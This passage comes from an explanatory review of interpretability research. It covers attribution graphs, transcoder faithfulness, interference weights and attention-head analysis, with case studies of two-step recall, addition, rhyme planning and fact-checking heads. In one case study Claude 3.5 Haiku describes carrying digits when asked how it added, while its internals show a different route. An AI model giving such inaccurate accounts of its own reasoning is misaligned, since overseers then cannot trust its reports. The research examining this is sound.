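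The word "National" hardly appears in the graph, even though the correct completion depends on its N already being in the prompt. Ameisen and colleagues suspect that the word acts mainly by influencing where attention heads attend.

### Two-step recall

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) applied the method to Claude 3.5 Haiku in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*. They estimate that their graphs gave satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The cases they published are successes, so they show that a mechanism exists but not how common it is.

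A model can complete the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" by combining two facts, that Dallas is in Texas and that the capital of Texas is Austin, or by using a learned direct association between Dallas and Austin. The graph contains both routes. In the two-step route, features for Dallas activate features for Texas, while the word "capital" activates features that promote the names of capitals, and the two sets together promote "Austin".

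Inhibiting the Dallas features weakened the Texas features but left those that promote capitals largely unaffected, and the model named other state capitals instead. Inhibiting the features that promote capitals made the model give answers that were not capitals.

The researchers also took the California features from a prompt about Oakland, then inhibited the Texas features and activated the California ones on the Dallas prompt. The model answered "Sacramento". This is stronger evidence than the inhibition results because almost any damage to a model can change its answer, but few changes would produce the specific capital that the graph implies. Swapping in places that are not US states sometimes required larger activations to change the answer.

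Lindsey and colleagues used similar swaps to study how Haiku gives the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese. Much of the circuit was the same in all three languages. When they replaced the antonym features with synonym features found on an English prompt, the model gave a suitable synonym in each language. The synonym features needed about four times their normal activation to take effect. The graph doesn't show how the antonym features lead from "small" to "large", apparently because these features act by changing attention patterns.

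### Addition

For the prompt "calc: 36+59=", Haiku's graph shows two main routes to 95. One adds approximate values, one near 36 and one near 60, to get a sum near 92. The other uses the last digits, 6 and 9, to get a sum ending in 5. The output features combine the two results.

Between the features for the two numbers and those for the sum are what Ameisen and colleagues call lookup table features, such as one that responds when one number ends in 6 and the other in 9. Such a step is necessary because a feature's input is a sum of separate contributions. Let u(a) be the contribution of the first number and v(b) that of the second. Then

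[u(1) + v(4)] + [u(2) + v(3)] = [u(1) + v(3)] + [u(2) + v(4)]

If a feature is computed directly from the two numbers, each number adds a fixed amount to its input, and the feature is active when the total is above a threshold. A feature for "the sum is 5" must be active for 1 + 4 and 2 + 3, so both of their totals must be above the threshold. The totals for 1 + 3 and 2 + 4 are made up of the same four amounts, so at least one of them must be above the threshold too. No such feature can therefore be active for exactly the pairs that sum to 5.

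The interventions mostly matched the graph. Reversing the features for a final 6 disrupted the route for last digits but left the approximate route mostly intact, and the model answered 98. The tens digit stayed the same and the last digit became that of 9 + 9. However, reversing the features for a final 9 gave 91, not the 92 that 6 + 6 would suggest. Ameisen and colleagues warn against reading too much into such numbers.

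One lookup feature was also active in texts that contain no explicit sum. In a list of citations, Haiku had to predict the publication year of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. Volume 1 appeared in 1960, so the answer is 1959 + 36 = 1995, which again adds numbers ending in 6 and 9. When Lindsey and colleagues replaced the lookup feature with one for two numbers ending in 9, the predicted year changed to 1998. This is good evidence that the feature does arithmetic, because the citation list is very different from the prompt where they first found it.

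When Lindsey and colleagues asked Haiku how it had added 36 and 59, it described adding the ones, carrying the 1 and adding the tens. The attribution graph shows no such procedure. They suggest that the model learned to explain addition from explanations in its training data, and learned to add by a separate process.

Addition is also unusual because researchers can run every two-digit problem and see exactly when a feature is active. This revealed mistakes in labels based on ordinary text examples. For instance, researchers had mistaken the lookup feature for 6 and 9 for a feature for sums ending in 5. They have no comparable check for features that represent vaguer concepts, such as harmful requests, so those labels are probably less accurate.

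### Planning a rhyme

When Haiku wrote a rhyming couplet, it represented candidate rhymes before it began the second line. Given the first line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it," the model wrote "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". The attribution graph for "rabbit" led back to the line break between the two lines, where features for the words "rabbit" and "habit" were already active. Features for the sound at the end of "grab it" had activated them. Lindsey and colleagues had expected the model to improvise the second line and choose a rhyme only at the last word, which is possible for a model that outputs one token at a time.

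The researchers then suppressed the features for "rabbit" and "habit" and activated one for "green", which they had found in another poem. This changed the predicted last word, but only if they intervened at the line break. The planned word also affected the words before it. In the attribution graph for the word "like", the rabbit features promoted features for comparisons, and suppressing the rabbit features changed "like" to a word that could lead up to "habit".

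The researchers repeated the intervention on a random sample of 25 poems, activating the features for "rabbit" or "green", and the new line ended with the chosen word 70 per cent of the time. The model often adapted the whole line to fit. After a first line about moonlight, for example, it produced "Upon the meadow's verdant green." But they found features for a planned word in only about half of the poems they examined. Either the CLT had no features for the other words, or Haiku doesn't always plan.

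### Planning in open models

Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, looked for planning in Qwen-3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. They argue that planning requires more than a future word being readable from the model's activations. The word's representation must cause the model to produce that word later (forward planning) and also to produce earlier words that lead up to it (backward planning). If a feature for Austin were active at "Texas" in "The capital of Texas is Austin", that would not be backward planning, because a model can predict "is" without representing the capital.

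The choice between "a" and "an" is a simple test of backward planning. The prompt "Someone who handles financial records is" should continue with "an" only because the word after that is "accountant". The 14-billion-parameter model chose "an" in over 80 per cent of the cases that required it, while the two smallest models always chose "a".

The graphs contained features for "accountant" that promoted "an", partly through other features for articles. When the model had correctly predicted "an", setting these planning features to zero made "an" less likely. When it had failed to predict "an", multiplying them by five made "an" much more likely, whereas boosting random features did not help. The interventions also worked in the models with 4 and 8 billion parameters, which often got the article wrong, so Hanna and Ameisen describe these models' planning as nascent. The interventions had almost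 no effect when the right answer was "a", presumably because the models predict "a" by default.

A simpler explanation might be that the vector the "accountant" feature writes happens to raise the logit of "an" directly, without any plan. To test this, Hanna and Ameisen changed the planning features while holding all other features fixed. The effects were much weaker, and boosting the features harmed the prediction as often as it helped. Another possibility is that the model treats "an accountant" as a single unit. Hanna and Ameisen reply that this is much less plausible for "is" and "are", which models also choose correctly before a number they have not yet output.

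The evidence for planning in couplets was weaker. The larger models rhymed more than half the time, and their graphs often contained features for the required rhyme, but Hanna and Ameisen found no sign that these features shaped the words leading up to it. When they steered models towards a chosen word in ordinary prose, they did see both forms of planning, which became stronger with model size. So not every capable model plans couplets the way Haiku does.

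Patching experiments support this conclusion, with one exception. In *Where's the Plan?*, replacing the state at the line break had almost no effect in Llama-3 models of up to 70 billion parameters, as in the Qwen3 models described earlier. In Gemma-3-27B, the same patch made the second line follow the other rhyme in up to 63 per cent of samples. The effect moved from the rhyme word to the line break at around layer 30. The 63 per cent is imprecise because it comes from only five pairs of prompts, but the difference from the other models is clear. A linear classifier could read the coming rhyme from the line break in the largest models of all three families, so this result could not show which model used the information.

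### Tools for building graphs

The main obstacle to building graphs for a new model is training the transcoders. Ameisen and colleagues estimate that training a CLT on one H100 GPU would take about 210 hours for the 2-billion-parameter version of Gemma 2 and about 3,800 hours for the 9-billion-parameter version. Separate transcoders for each layer, which Hanna and Ameisen used for Qwen-3, need fewer parameters for the same number of features, and the rest of the method stays the same.

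Researchers who have transcoders for a model can compute graphs with circuit-tracer, an open-source library. Anthropic also released the code for its graph viewer, and the website Neuronpedia displays graphs and feature information for selected models. Other libraries let researchers compare circuit-discovery methods. *CircuitKIT* (2026), for example, offers thirteen algorithms through a common interface, along with six diagnostics and matched baselines for evaluating the results.

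Labelling and grouping features still takes a lot of human work. *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (2025) proposes a clustering method to reduce this work. *Semantic Optimal Transport for Sparse Autoencoder Feature Matching and Circuit Compression* (2026) also groups features automatically, and on the Dallas prompt its groups resembled ones made by hand. That is encouraging, but the comparison is qualitative, and the Dallas graph is one of the easiest to interpret.

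## How far attribution graphs match the model they describe

An attribution graph describes a replacement model, but researchers want to understand the original model. Three questions about how well the two match are easy to confuse: whether the features reconstruct the original's activations, whether the graph accounts for the output, and whether the original produces that output by the same steps. Ameisen and colleagues call the last of these mechanistic faithfulness and measure it by how similarly the two models respond to perturbations.

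### An exact match on one prompt

The local replacement model matches the original exactly on the prompt it was built for only because researchers add back whatever the features fail to reconstruct. A dictionary with no active features would also match the original exactly, even though its graph would explain nothing, because the error nodes would contain the entire output of every MLP.

Two models can give the same output on one prompt and still work differently, just as x² and x + 2 both equal 4 at x = 2 but equal 9 and 5 at x = 3. To find out whether two models work in the same way, researchers have to change something and compare what happens.

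### Reconstruction and output

Reconstruction error measures how far a CLT's output is from the MLPs' output, relative to the size of the MLP outputs and averaged over layers. For the largest CLTs it was about 11.5 per cent on the 18-layer research model and 21.7 per cent on Claude 3.5 Haiku. The CLT receives the original model's activations at every layer in this test, so an error in one layer doesn't affect the next.

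Errors accumulate when the CLT replaces all the MLPs at once, which reduced agreement on the top token to 50 per cent for the research model. *Understanding AI from the Inside* gives this as a share of prompts from the Pile, a public collection of text, but Ameisen and colleagues had kept only tokens that the original model predicted correctly with less than 80 per cent confidence. Agreement would probably be higher on ordinary text, which has many easy tokens. *Can Cross-Layer Transcoders Replace Vision Transformer Activations?* (2026) similarly found that replacing the late layers of an image model did little harm, but replacing every layer at every position reduced performance.

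Two further scores measure how much of a graph's influence passes through features instead of error nodes. Suppose an output logit gets 90 per cent of its input from feature A, A gets 80 per cent from feature B, and B gets 70 per cent from the prompt's tokens. Error nodes supply the rest. The replacement score is the share of influence that we can trace all the way from the tokens to the output:

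0.9 × 0.8 × 0.7 ≈ 0.50

The completeness score gives partial credit. It averages the share of each node's input that doesn't come from errors, weighting each node by its influence on the output, which here is 1 for the logit, 0.9 for A and 0.72 for B:

(1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.72 × 0.7) / (1 + 0.9 + 0.72) ≈ 0.81

On one example prompt from a patent text, a graph built with a cross-layer transcoder (CLT) had a completeness score of 0.80 and a replacement score of 0.61. A graph built with a separate transcoder for each layer scored 0.78 and 0.37. CLTs also did better on average over a larger set of prompts.

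The CLT's much higher replacement score may be mostly due to its shorter paths. On another prompt, the average path from the tokens to the output had 2.3 steps with the CLT and 3.7 with per-layer transcoders. If each step keeps a share equal to the completeness score, the replacement scores should be about 0.80^2.3 ≈ 0.60 for the CLT and 0.78^3.7 ≈ 0.40 for per-layer transcoders, close to the actual figures. This calculation is rough because it combines two prompts. Shorter paths are a real advantage only if the original model's paths are short too.

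Newer CLTs for small open models have higher scores. *CLT-Forge* (2026), which presents a library for training them, reports replacement scores of about 0.8 and completeness of about 0.95 on GPT-2 and Llama-3.2-1B, with 70 to 80 per cent of the variance explained. The models and prompts differ from Anthropic's, so the figures are not directly comparable. None of these scores measures whether the original model uses the same steps as the attribution graph.

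### Perturbing both models

To test the graphs against the original model, Ameisen and colleagues ablated every feature in the graphs for 20 prompts and recorded how much the later features changed. They compared these changes with the influence the graph assigns to each pair of features. The average rank correlation was 0.72, where 1 would mean the two measures rank all the pairs in the same order.

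This is fairly strong agreement, but only on the size of the effects, because the influence scores ignore whether one feature excites or inhibits another. The method itself also produces some of the agreement, because these interventions are almost guaranteed to confirm the graph's direct edges.

A more demanding test applies the same perturbation to the original and to the local replacement model, then compares the resulting changes in later layers. One layer on, the changes had a cosine similarity of about 0.8 and a normalised squared error of about 0.4. These two figures are consistent with each other. If both changes have length 1, the squared distance between them is

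1 + 1 − 2 × 0.8 = 0.4

At this point the two models respond with changes of roughly equal size in somewhat different directions. The discrepancies then grow from layer to layer, much more in the size of the changes than in their direction. Ameisen and colleagues suspect this happens because the local replacement model keeps the normalisation factors fixed, while the original model recalculates them.

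Larger dictionaries reconstructed activations better but were no more faithful on this test, and there were signs that they were slightly less faithful. CLTs had no clear advantage over per-layer transcoders either. Their cosine similarities were about the same, and the per-layer transcoders had a smaller squared error one layer later, although their errors then grew slightly faster. Better reconstruction and higher replacement scores therefore don't guarantee that a graph shows the steps the original model takes.

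### How a cross-layer transcoder can skip steps

Because a CLT can merge repeated steps, it can also leave out steps that the original model performs. In the Copenhagen example, per-layer transcoders show more than a concept being amplified. Features for Copenhagen activate a feature for Denmark, and then features for the two places reinforce each other over several layers. The CLT graph shows none of these interactions. If they also occur in the original model, the CLT graph is unfaithful.

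*Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* (2026) shows that a CLT can also skip an essential step, using a toy model whose true circuit is known. The toy model has two MLP layers and computes (a XOR b) AND (c XOR d). Each input is 1 or −1, and XOR is true if its two inputs differ. The first layer has four neurons:

e = ReLU(a − b − 1), f = ReLU(b − a − 1)

g = ReLU(c − d − 1), h = ReLU(d − c − 1)

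If a = 1 and b = −1, then e = 1 and f = 0. If a and b are equal, both neurons are 0. The sum e + f + g + h therefore counts how many of the two XORs are true, and the second layer needs only one neuron to give the answer:

i = ReLU(e + f + g + h − 1)

A CLT trained on this model reconstructed both layers perfectly without activating any second-layer features. Four of its first-layer features each activated on one of the four inputs for which the answer is true, and wrote the answer directly into the second layer's output. The CLT turned a two-step circuit into two one-step circuits, one from the inputs to e, f, g and h and the other from the inputs to the answer. In the original model, the answer depends on e, f, g and h, so the model can't compute it if the connection between the layers is cut. Per-layer transcoders, which can't write to a later layer, recovered the intermediate step.

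The sparsity penalty favours the shortcut because it depends on the length of a feature's decoder vectors joined together. A feature that writes a vector of length 1 to each of two layers has a joined length of √2 ≈ 1.41, while two features that each write such a vector to one layer have a total length of 2. For strongly active features, the penalty levels off, so one feature incurs half the penalty of two. Absorption in SAEs happens for much the same reason, but here an early feature absorbs a later step of the computation.

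The CLT and the toy model agree on all 16 possible inputs. The essay *how far can observation take us* calls this kind of agreement observational faithfulness and asks whether it is enough to identify the right explanation. In this case it clearly isn't. But the toy model doesn't show how common the problem is, because a lookup table is easy to build for 16 inputs and may be impossible to build for most of what a language model does.

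There is some preliminary evidence from real models. The same researchers examined how Gemma 2 2B completes the phrase "publish, distribute, sublicense, and/or" from the MIT software licence with "sell". In the graph from per-layer transcoders, general features for lists of present-tense verbs contributed to the answer, and suppressing them changed it to "selling". The researchers found no counterpart to these features in the CLT graph, which suggested that the model had memorised the passage. Nobody knows the true mechanism, so the per-layer graph could be the misleading one. But a researcher who used only one of the tools would have reached a different conclusion about memorisation depending on which tool it was.

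### Transcoders that memorise

Transcoders for a single layer can also be unfaithful. Olah (2025), in *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness*, used a layer that computes the absolute value of each of its inputs, which takes two neurons per input:

y_i = ReLU(x_i) + ReLU(−x_i)

A transcoder normally learned almost exactly these units. But when Olah repeated one data point, p = (1, 1, 1, 0, 0, …), so that it made up 5 per cent of the training data, the transcoder developed a feature that responds specifically to p and outputs p. Using one active feature for p instead of three lowers the sparsity penalty. The original layer does not treat p specially, so anyone who read this feature as part of the mechanism would wrongly conclude that the layer had memorised p.

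Olah connects the problem to the switch from SAEs to transcoders. An SAE describes what the activations contain, so an awkward set of features may make the model's computation hard to follow but doesn't change it. A transcoder replaces a computation and may perform it in a different way. Per-layer transcoders have to match the original after every layer, which limits how far they can diverge. Cross-layer transcoders (CLTs) are less constrained, because an early feature can contribute directly to the outputs of later layers.

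Changing one input shows that the transcoder has memorised the point p. If x₁ rises from 1 to 1.1, the original layer changes only y₁. The transcoder's feature for p responds to the sum of x₁, x₂ and x₃ and writes to all three outputs, so it changes them together. Olah therefore added a penalty for differences between the Jacobian of the layer and that of the transcoder. A Jacobian describes how each output responds to a small change in each input. The penalty removed the feature for p but left some of the other features slightly distorted.

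The method may be hard to apply to language models. Olah expects superposition to add many small side effects to a real layer's Jacobian, and a transcoder should not copy them. He describes the work as very preliminary.

### What interventions can check

The argument for cross-layer transcoders (CLTs) is that they produce shorter paths, which are easier to read and less likely to be broken by a feature missing from the dictionary. Researchers can then test the important claims on the original model. To make these tests fairer, Lindsey and colleagues chose their feature labels and groups before measuring the effects of interventions.

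Interventions on the model support some of a graph's claims well. When replacing the Texas features with California ones changes "Austin" to "Sacramento", it is hard to see how the model could be ignoring the state. Interventions are weaker evidence about steps that a graph leaves out. In the Boolean toy model, when both XORs are true, the CLT graph implies that suppressing the active first-layer feature will remove the answer. Doing this in the original model sets e, f, g and h to 0, and the second layer then computes ReLU(0 − 1) = 0. The answer disappears as predicted, so the graph passes the test even though it shows the wrong path.

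A better test would erase e, f, g and h and leave everything else unchanged. According to the graph, this would not affect the answer, but the original model would no longer produce it. The graph gives no reason to try this test, because it shows no connection between those values and the answer.

The published interventions used to test attribution graphs are coarse. Researchers usually change a group of features at once and check whether other features and the output move in the expected direction. They typically try several ranges of layers and use the one with the largest effect, often setting activations well outside their normal range. In principle, a graph predicts how much each feature affects every later one. Ameisen and colleagues found that these predictions were reasonably good a few layers after a perturbation but much worse many layers later. The interventions therefore support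 claims that a group of features matters and pushes the output in a certain direction, but they give much less support for claims about the exact path.

### Errors, missing features and groups

Sometimes the graph contains no path that researchers can check. Ameisen and colleagues gave Haiku a scrambled request for malware, an office macro "TAhT SEaRChEs fOS AND EtEIaFTxLRS pASWORdS". Haiku refused, and features related to refusal were active just before its answer. But almost all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes, so the researchers couldn't trace what had activated the refusal features. The CLT's training data probably included little text like this. This is a serious limitation for safety work, where unusual prompts are often the ones that most need explaining.

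An attribution graph shows only active features, although a model's answer may depend on a feature being inactive. Haiku has "can't answer" features that are active by default when it replies to a user, and features for familiar people and for questions with known answers suppress them. To explain why Haiku invents an answer, we may need to know why the "can't answer" features were inactive, but the standard graph leaves them out.

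Researchers can add an inactive feature to a graph if they already suspect that it matters. Lindsey and colleagues found the relevant inactive features by comparing prompts about Michael Jordan with prompts about the invented "Michael Batkin". Without such a comparison, researchers would have to consider tens of millions of inactive features. Ameisen and colleagues suggest looking for features that would become active after a single ablation.

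The published diagrams leave out still more. For one acronym prompt, the graph scored 0.70 for completeness with the default pruning, compared with 0.87 with more lenient pruning. Researchers then select part of the pruned graph and group its features by hand. Ameisen and colleagues chose not to measure how much of the behaviour these final diagrams account for, because the diagrams omit necessary but uninteresting parts, such as features that indicate that the prompt is a maths problem.

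Some grouping is unavoidable because single features are often too specific. Ameisen and colleagues wrote 12 prompts that Haiku completes with "during" and found no feature that was active on all of them. A group such as "say 'during'" may therefore have different members on different prompts, which makes it hard to tell whether two graphs show the same mechanism. *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* compares the effect of steering a labelled group with that of steering a random set of features. The random set has the same number of features in each layer but none from any labelled group, and if steering it works equally well, the label explains nothing.

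Lindsey and colleagues estimate that attribution graphs gave satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts they tried, though this is an informal judgement rather than a measured success rate. They add that even in the successful cases, the graphs capture only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms. They warn that an audit based on the method could easily miss the computation that matters for safety.

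### Weights that hold across prompts

An attribution graph describes the model's computation on a single prompt. The direct weights between transcoder features could in principle describe the model across prompts, but superposition adds misleading connections.

The three features in a plane, 120 degrees apart, give a simple example. Suppose a circuit should only copy each feature to itself, so that the ideal weight is 1 from each feature to itself and 0 between different features. If the circuit reads and writes along the features' own directions, the weight between two different features is

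d_i · d_j = −0.5

The −0.5 is an interference weight, which exists only because the features have to share two dimensions. Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025), in *A Toy Model of Interference Weights*, describe such weights as essentially noise that makes the model's predictions worse or at least doesn't improve them. When they trained the same kind of toy network twice, the useful weights were positive both times, while the interference weights were independent between runs. In a more realistic version, useful and interference weights overlapped in size, so researchers can't simply discard the small ones. Avoiding interference was their main reason for studying one prompt at a time.

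When Ameisen and colleagues looked only at features active on two-digit additions, most of the connections made sense. Across features in general, though, many of the largest positive weights connected pairs that were never active together in a sample of about 150 million tokens.

Turner, Wu and Batson (2026) measured the harm directly in *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*. Their one-layer transformer can complete the word "ACETYLCHOLINE", whose last two tokens are "IN" and "E". But the largest direct weight from "IN" favours "utions", which never follows "IN" in the training data. Whenever this weight affects the output, it makes the prediction worse. The weight connects one token to another, so a poor dictionary can't be the cause.

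One analysis estimated how much each weight affects the output probabilities, and whether it is helpful (removing it would raise the loss) or harmful (removing it would lower the loss). The great majority of the weights with the largest effects were helpful, while those with moderate effects were a mixture of helpful and harmful. Removing the 70 per cent with the smallest effects raised the loss by only about 0.01 nats.

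Writing out all the connections in a single-layer model expanded its 2.9 million parameters into about 331 million weights, which was far from a readable description of the model. Nearly half of a random sample of these weights had a helpful effect on average, so keeping every helpful weight would still leave researchers with tens of millions to interpret. Turner and colleagues suspect that solving this will require a different set of units, in which most of the weights are unnecessary, rather than better methods for scoring weights.

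## Explaining where attention heads look, in terms of features

Claude 3.5 Haiku completes "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt" with "Sally". The attribution graph for this prompt has a strong edge from the "Sally" features at that word's position directly to the output. This shows that the output depends on "Sally" being in the prompt, but not why the model copied "Sally" rather than another word, such as "visiting" or "sad". The 2021 analysis of induction heads had explained this kind of choice. A query at the second "Aunt" matches a key at "Sally" that encodes the preceding word, "Aunt".

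The graph misses this match because researchers hold the attention patterns fixed when they build it, so it includes the OV circuits but not the QK circuits. Each edge also sums the effects of all the heads between two features, so the graph doesn't show which heads were involved. Kamath and colleagues described the problem in July 2025 and say it makes attribution graphs useless for many prompts, because the choice of where to attend is the crux of the computation for those prompts.

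Fixed attention patterns are still common. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) notes that transcoders cannot explain attention routing, and *DifFRACT* (Mazur, Konovalova and Alanov, 2026) holds the patterns fixed in its graphs for image-generating transformers.

### QK attribution

The attention score between a query position i and a key position j, before softmax, is

s_ij = x_iᵀ W_QK x_j, where W_QK = W_QᵀW_K

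The score is bilinear, meaning that it is linear in each of the two residual stream vectors when the other is fixed. Kamath and colleagues use this to split it into contributions from pairs of features. They train a sparse autoencoder (SAE) on the residual stream and write each vector as a sum of active features, a constant b and an error ε:

x_i = Σ_m a_m v_m + b + ε_i

x_j = Σ_n c_n v_n + b + ε_j

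Here a_m and c_n are the activations of the features, and v_m and v_n are their directions. Multiplying out gives

s_ij = Σ_m Σ_n a_m c_n (v_mᵀ W_QK v_n) + terms that contain b or ε

QK attribution breaks an attention score into feature-based terms that add up exactly to the score. Researchers sort the terms by size and read the largest. Elhage and colleagues used the same kind of expansion in 2021, with token embeddings instead of features.

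Suppose two features are active at the query position, with strengths 2 and 1, and two at the key position, with strengths 3 and 1. The weight v_mᵀ W_QK v_n is 0.5 for the first feature on each side and −0.4 for the second feature on each side, and all other weights are zero. The score is then

2 × 3 × 0.5 + 1 × 1 × (−0.4) = 3 − 0.4 = 2.6

The first pair of features accounts for the head's attraction to this position, and the second pair slightly reduces it.

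This explains the score but not how much attention the position gets, which also depends on the scores of other positions. Suppose there is only one other position. If its score is 0, softmax gives our position e^2.6 / (e^2.6 + 1) ≈ 0.93 of the attention. If its score is also 2.6, each position gets 0.5, even though the breakdown of our position's score is the same. To explain the attention pattern, we would also have to explain the other position's score.

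Kamath and colleagues acknowledge that they can calculate the terms for every position, including negative terms, but have no automatic way to pick out the competing positions that matter. For example, a head could attend to one kind of token when it is present and to another kind otherwise, by scoring the first kind higher. Analyzing one pair of positions at a time would miss this rule.

Some terms can be ignored, however, because the ratio between the attention on two positions depends only on the difference between their scores. Anything that adds the same amount to every position's score has no effect. *Interactions Between Crosscoder Features* (2026) separates such terms by splitting the query and the key each into an average part and a part specific to the position, which gives four terms. The two terms with the average key are the same for every key position, apart from any effect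 of position encoding, so they cancel. Of the other two, the term with the average query shows which tokens the head attends to whatever the query is, and the term with the specific query shows particular pairings. When the paper divided the specific parts into features for one example, one pair of features contributed much more than any other.

Position is harder to include. Many models encode it by rotating the queries and keys by an amount that depends on the token's position, so part of the score comes from information that isn't in the residual stream. QK attribution also depends on the quality of the SAE, because the SAE's errors contribute to the score just as its features do. *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances* (2026) finds matching query and key features without an SAE.

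### Head loadings

QK attribution can be run on any head and any pair of positions, and most of the results would be irrelevant to a given answer. Researchers therefore need to know which heads carry the edges they care about. For a source feature s at position j and a target feature t at position i in the next layer, the contribution of head h to the edge is

a_s a_t A^h_ij (v_tᵀ W_O^h W_V^h v_s)

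The bracket measures how well the head's OV circuit turns the source feature into the target feature, and A^h_ij is the head's attention from i to j. Suppose two heads connect the features. The first has an OV term of 0.5 and an attention of 0.8, and the second has 0.2 and 0.5. Their products are 0.4 and 0.1, so the first head's loading, meaning its share of what attention contributes to the edge, is 80 per cent.

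The calculation is easy only because the features are one layer apart. With more layers between them, information can pass through a chain of heads. If each layer has 12 heads, it can go through any one of them or skip the layer, giving 13 options per layer. A single edge spanning five layers therefore has 13⁵ = 371,293 possible paths. Cross-layer transcoders (CLTs) don't help, because their features are often many layers apart.

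Kamath and colleagues solved this by putting features at every layer, so that no edge can pass through more than one head in succession. They considered three ways to do this and chose SAEs on the residual stream. The other two, which model the output of each attention layer, accumulated errors from layer to layer until error nodes dominated the graphs.

The new graphs use SAEs on the residual stream instead of transcoders. They explain more about attention, but the effect of one feature on another through an MLP is no longer linear, so their edges through MLPs may hold only for the prompt in question.

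### An induction head described with features

Kamath and colleagues returned to the Aunt Sally example with both tools, first to find what makes the model copy "Sally" at the second "Aunt". The relevant edges ran through a small set of heads, and the QK attributions suggested that these heads combine two searches, one for any name and one for the name of an aunt or uncle.

To test this, they changed the "name of aunt/uncle" features at "Sally" only in the QK circuits of the heads with high loadings, roughly 3 to 10 per cent of all heads. When they removed the features, the model stopped copying "Sally" and predicted generic names for aunts. The OV circuits were unchanged, so the heads could still have copied "Sally" if they had attended to it. This is therefore good evidence about the QK side in particular.

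They think they had to change so many heads because of self-repair, in which later heads start attending to "Sally" when earlier ones stop. When they froze the other heads' attention patterns, changing fewer than half as many was enough.

Kamath and colleagues then asked how the "Sally" position had received the information that it held an aunt's name. One set of heads carried most of the edges from "Aunt" to "Sally", turning features for "Aunt" into features for "the last token was Aunt". In the 2021 account, a previous-token head does this by attending one position back. In Haiku, the attention score came mainly from a match between "first name" features at "Sally" and "title preceding a name" features at "Aunt". But they left out the effects of position, which could matter a lot here because, if a text mentions several people with titles, each name should attend to the nearest title.

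A similar prompt about "Aunt Mary Sue", which breaks off after the second "Aunt Mary", shows that a head can make several matches at once. Features for "Mary" at the query matched features for "the token after Mary" at the key, and features for names of aunts and uncles matched each other. The "Mary" features interacted little with the features for aunts and uncles.

If a head's QK circuit compared the two positions along a single direction, each pair would contribute a product u_m w_n, with one factor for each position. Both matches are strong, so u₁w₁ and u₂w₂ are nonzero, which means that all four factors and the cross terms u₁w₂ and u₂w₁ are nonzero too. Since the cross terms are weak, the heads must compare at least two directions. Kamath and colleagues found several further interactions on this prompt and call even the two-match picture a dramatic oversimplification.

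The method also filled a gap in the attribution graph for opposites. On the French prompt for the opposite of "petit", a limited set of heads turned features for "small" into features for "large". Inhibiting "opposite" features on the query side made the model predict words such as "peu" and "faible", which are close in meaning to "petit". Inhibiting "adjective" features on the key side had a similar but smaller effect.

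### Choosing an answer

Multiple-choice questions are a clear example of a task that depends on where the model attends. Kamath and colleagues asked Haiku what year World War II ended, with the options (A) 1776, (B) 1945 and (C) 1865. The original attribution graph had an edge from "B" in the question to "B" in the output, but that edge doesn't show how the model picked B.

The head loadings pointed to a fairly small group of heads. On the key side, "correct answer" features were active on the tokens of option B. These interacted with features at the end of the prompt that indicate a multiple-choice answer is due. They also interacted with the constant on the query side, so these heads have some tendency to attend to correct answers in any context.

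Kamath and colleagues tested this by suppressing the "correct answer" features on the tokens of option B and adding them to the tokens of A or C. They report that the results supported the mechanism. This test is more specific than steering the output towards "A", because it changes only what the heads use to distinguish the options.

The researchers could show how the model used the "correct answer" features, but not how it determined that 1945 was correct. Those features seem to depend on features for 1945 as the end of the war and on features for the question, but error nodes hid the inputs from other tokens.

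### Checking whether a banana is yellow

Haiku answers "Yes" when asked whether the colour of a banana is yellow and "No" when asked whether it is red. Kamath and colleagues found no clear evidence that the model works out the colour of a banana and compares it with the colour in the question, as they had expected.

The graphs led back to a feature for plausible properties of things in the yellow case and a feature for discordant statements in the red case. Both features received strong inputs from the word "banana", mostly from generic noun features. These inputs differed somewhat between the two prompts, but not in a way that explained the different answers. The edges, however, ran through different heads, which Kamath and colleagues call concordance heads in the yellow case and discordance heads in the red case.

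The QK attributions explained which heads were active. The query is at the colour and the key is at "banana":

| Pair of features | Effect on concordance heads' score | Effect on discordance heads' score |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Yellow and banana | Raises it | Lowers it |
| Red and banana | Lowers it | Raises it |

A concordance head attends to "banana" if the colour fits, and its OV circuit writes a signal that the property is plausible. A discordance head attends if the colour doesn't fit and writes a signal that the property is implausible. The standard attribution graph cannot show this, because it contains neither the heads nor the match between colour and fruit.

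On the yellow prompt, Kamath and colleagues added a "red" feature and suppressed a "yellow" one only in the queries of these heads. Attention to "banana" fell in the concordance heads and rose in the discordance heads, and the answer changed to "No". Scaling up the output of just one head of either type could reverse an answer. Changing "No" to "Yes" with concordance heads was harder than changing "Yes" to "No" with discordance heads. Kamath and colleagues suggest that a statement has to pass several checks to count as correct, and that failing one is enough to reject it.

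The concordance heads were also involved when Haiku judged whether 18+5=23. In these heads, a feature at "23" for numbers separated by intervals of 5 matched the "5". When the prompt had 6 instead of 5, the signs reversed. Again, the researchers found no clear evidence that the model had first computed the sum.

Some further evidence doesn't depend on the SAE's features. The eigenvalues of W_QK tend to be positive in the concordance heads and negative in the discordance heads. Elhage and colleagues had used the same statistic to identify matching in induction heads. The published evidence covers only a few prompts, so it is unknown how many kinds of fact these heads can check.

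### Are single heads the right unit?

Head loadings and QK attributions both describe individual heads, which may be the wrong unit. A head can be polysemantic, with several unrelated functions. A function can also be spread over several heads that don't make sense alone, which researchers call attention superposition.

*HeadVis* (Luger, Kamath et al., 2026) explains why attention heads differ from neurons. A neuron writes to the residual stream along a single direction, so if it has two meanings, later layers need other neurons to tell them apart. A head can write along many directions, so it can keep unrelated results separate without help from other heads.

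Polysemantic heads seem to be very common. In *Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs with Sparse Autoencoders*, Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024) used SAE features to study every head in GPT-2 small and estimated that at least 90 per cent have several functions. They also found that some apparently redundant induction heads differ in how much preceding text they match, with some matching long stretches and others short ones.

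The main evidence for superposition comes from multi-token transcoders, which Jermyn, Lindsey and colleagues describe in *Progress on Attention*. A multi-token transcoder imitates an attention layer with features that move between positions:

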